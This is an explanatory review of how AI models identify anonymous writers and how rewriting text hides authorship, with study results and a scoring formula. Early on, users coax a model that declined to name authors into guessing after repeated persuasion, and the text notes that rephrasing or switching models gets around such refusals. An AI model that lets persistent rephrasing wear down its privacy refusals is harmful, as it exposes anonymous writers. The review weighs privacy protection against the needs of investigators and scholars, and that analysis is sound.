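Users noticed a similar change between two versions of Claude Opus. One person with a small online following reported that Opus 4.8 declined to guess far more often than Opus 4.7 and never named them when it did guess, even with prompts close to those that had worked before. Another user needed four rounds of persuasion to get any guess from Opus 4.8, and the right name was not among the first 20, though Opus 4.7 had named them at once from the same prompt. But Opus 4.8 had earlier identified this second user from 500 words of an unpublished post.

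These accounts are too few to measure a decline, and users' results with Opus 4.7 also varied. If the decline was real, Opus 4.8 may have learned less about these writers, become worse at recalling their names, or learned to withhold them. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell which. With an open model, researchers could give the base version a passage followed by "Posted by" and compare the probabilities it assigns to names with the post-trained version's answers about the same passage. Laubrock's experiments with human and AI text suggest that the two could differ a lot, since fine-tuning changed the models' answers much more than what probes could read from the text.

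Refusals make casual identification harder, but they offer little protection against someone who uses the API, rephrases the question or switches to another company's model. Open models are currently weak at identifying authors, which probably protects anonymous writers more than any refusal does. That protection will shrink as those models improve.

### Rewriting the text

Writers can also try to hide their style. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice, telling it to make the author's style less identifiable while preserving the content and meaning. Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name the authors. The researchers left Fable 5.2 and the ICML reviews out of this test. The table gives the percentage of authors named correctly, averaged over the two rewrites.

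| Texts | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | 41.2 | 15.6 | 40.7 | 14.9 |
| Reddit comments | 16.8 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Public reviews | 20.8 | 14.8 | 23.5 | 15.2 |
| Stories | 20.1 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 15.8 |
| Papers | 34.7 | 31.4 | 31.7 | 25.0 |

Rewriting eliminated more than 60% of the correct answers for private reviews. For papers, it eliminated only about 10% of Opus 5.5's correct answers and 20% of Argon's. Well-known fiction writers also remained easy to identify. Opus 5.5 rated the writers of 34 stories as very familiar, and it identified the writer for 32 of those stories from the originals and for an average of 27.5 from the rewrites.

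The results for papers fit the idea that the answers that survived rewriting depended on content and the ones that disappeared depended on style. A rewritten paper keeps its topic and citations, and Opus 5.5 could often name an author from the title and abstract alone. The results for stories are harder to interpret, because a rewritten novel excerpt may keep not only the names of recurring characters but also the writer's way of building a scene or withholding information, which many people would call style.

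The correct identifications lost after rewriting also have more than one possible explanation. A rewrite can remove a revealing detail, and it makes every text read like a Gemini model's prose. Models seldom name the person behind a machine-written review, so some of the decline may come from the text sounding like AI rather than from the loss of the author's habits. A useful control would be to have Argon rewrite the same texts just as thoroughly while trying to keep each author's style.

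Even so, the private reviews are hard to reconcile with the view that content alone explains identification. Most of the correct answers disappeared after rewriting, even though the rewrites were supposed to keep the criticisms. The main weakness of this evidence is that only six people wrote the reviews.

#### What disguise costs in meaning

Researchers usually test methods built to hide authorship against a much weaker identifier, a classifier that chooses among a few known authors. *StyleRemix* (Fisher, Hallinan and colleagues, 2024) measured each author on seven features, such as length, formality and sarcasm, and rewrote the text to move the author's most unusual features toward the average. Its best versions lowered the classifier's accuracy by 42% on blogs but by only about 12% on scholarly passages. The scholarly passages also changed more in meaning, scoring 69 out of 100 for similarity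 to the originals, compared with 74 for the blogs.

In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama model read five samples of a person's writing and describe the sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. The model then rewrote new texts to suppress those habits. They measured identification with F1, a score that combines the share of a classifier's attributions that are right with the share of each author's texts it finds. F1 fell from 66 to 26 for ten bloggers and from 77 to 21 for nine reviewers. The rewritten texts scored about 0.70 for similarity in meaning to the originals, where an unchanged text scores 1. With a different small model, the rewritten blogs stayed closer in meaning to the originals, at 0.82, but F1 fell only to 49.

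An opponent who knows about the rewriting method identifies authors more accurately. When Khan and colleagues retrained the classifier on rewritten reviews, its F1 was 35. They suspect that some of the remaining success comes from content, because classifiers do not separate content from style.

They compared their method with rewriting that uses differential privacy, which adds randomness to word choice and so protects an individual text rather than the training data. A strict setting reduced F1 for the bloggers to 7 but made the text unreadable. Its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the words are to a language model, rose from 41 to about 8,770. A looser setting left F1 at 58, so it did little to hide who wrote the text.

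Rewriting may also be partly reversible. In *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy*, Nguyen, Hu and Le (2025) had language models take turns disguising an author's style and imitating it. Disguise usually had the stronger effect, but repeated imitation gradually brought back parts of the original style. The researchers measured style largely by word frequencies and perplexity, so their results provide little evidence about subtler habits.

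#### Accounts with many texts

Small traces also add up when someone posts regularly under one pseudonym. Picking one account out of 250 takes about 8 bits of information. If each rewritten post revealed half a bit, and the posts were independent, 16 posts would be enough.

Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, designed a method for whole accounts. It condenses each post to its core meaning, generates several new versions, and discards the half closest in style to the original. It then chooses among the rest by how they affect a bundle of the user's posts. For each candidate c, it computes

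score(c) = α · (similarity to the same user's other bundle) − (1 − α) · (similarity to the most similar bundles by other users)

where α sets the balance between the two aims. A low score means that the user's two bundles look unlike each other and like everyone else's.

The test used 250 Reddit users who had written about financial hardship. The attacker had a bundle of rewritten posts from one user and ranked other bundles by how likely they were to come from the same user. The attacker's score was the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right user, times 100, so always ranking the right user second would score 50. The score was as low as 2.2 with one post per bundle. With 16 posts it reached 39.8, compared with 54.7 and 92.7 for two older methods that treat each post separately. The rewritten posts scored about 73 out of 100 for preserving meaning.

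This is a real improvement, but accounts with many posts are still quite easy to link. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that topics, events and preferences can remain in the rewritten text. The attacker was trying to link accounts, so the test does not measure how often a frontier model could name the person behind them. Making one user's posts resemble other people's may also lead somebody to blame the wrong person for them.

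### What people would lose

Some people have good reasons to identify a writer, such as investigators tracing a threatening letter or scholars trying to settle who wrote a disputed book. Ma and colleagues warn that people could use rewriting to avoid responsibility for harmful posts. A good rewriting system removes much of the evidence that attribution methods rely on, including methods that do not use language models.

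Changes to training data would hinder literary scholarship less than refusals would. Literary scholars usually compare a disputed text with samples by each candidate, as Mosteller and Wallace did with the *Federalist* papers. A model that had never linked Hamilton's style to his name could still compare the samples. Developers could also keep the bylines of long-dead authors, who have no anonymity to protect. A model that declined every question about authorship would be useless for this work, even if it had the necessary knowledge.

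The loss would be greater when there is no list of suspects, as with an anonymous threat or an unsigned story in an old magazine, since the investigator then needs the model to supply a name. It is hard to keep that ability for threats and remove it for whistleblowers, because a model would use the same link between style and name to identify either writer.
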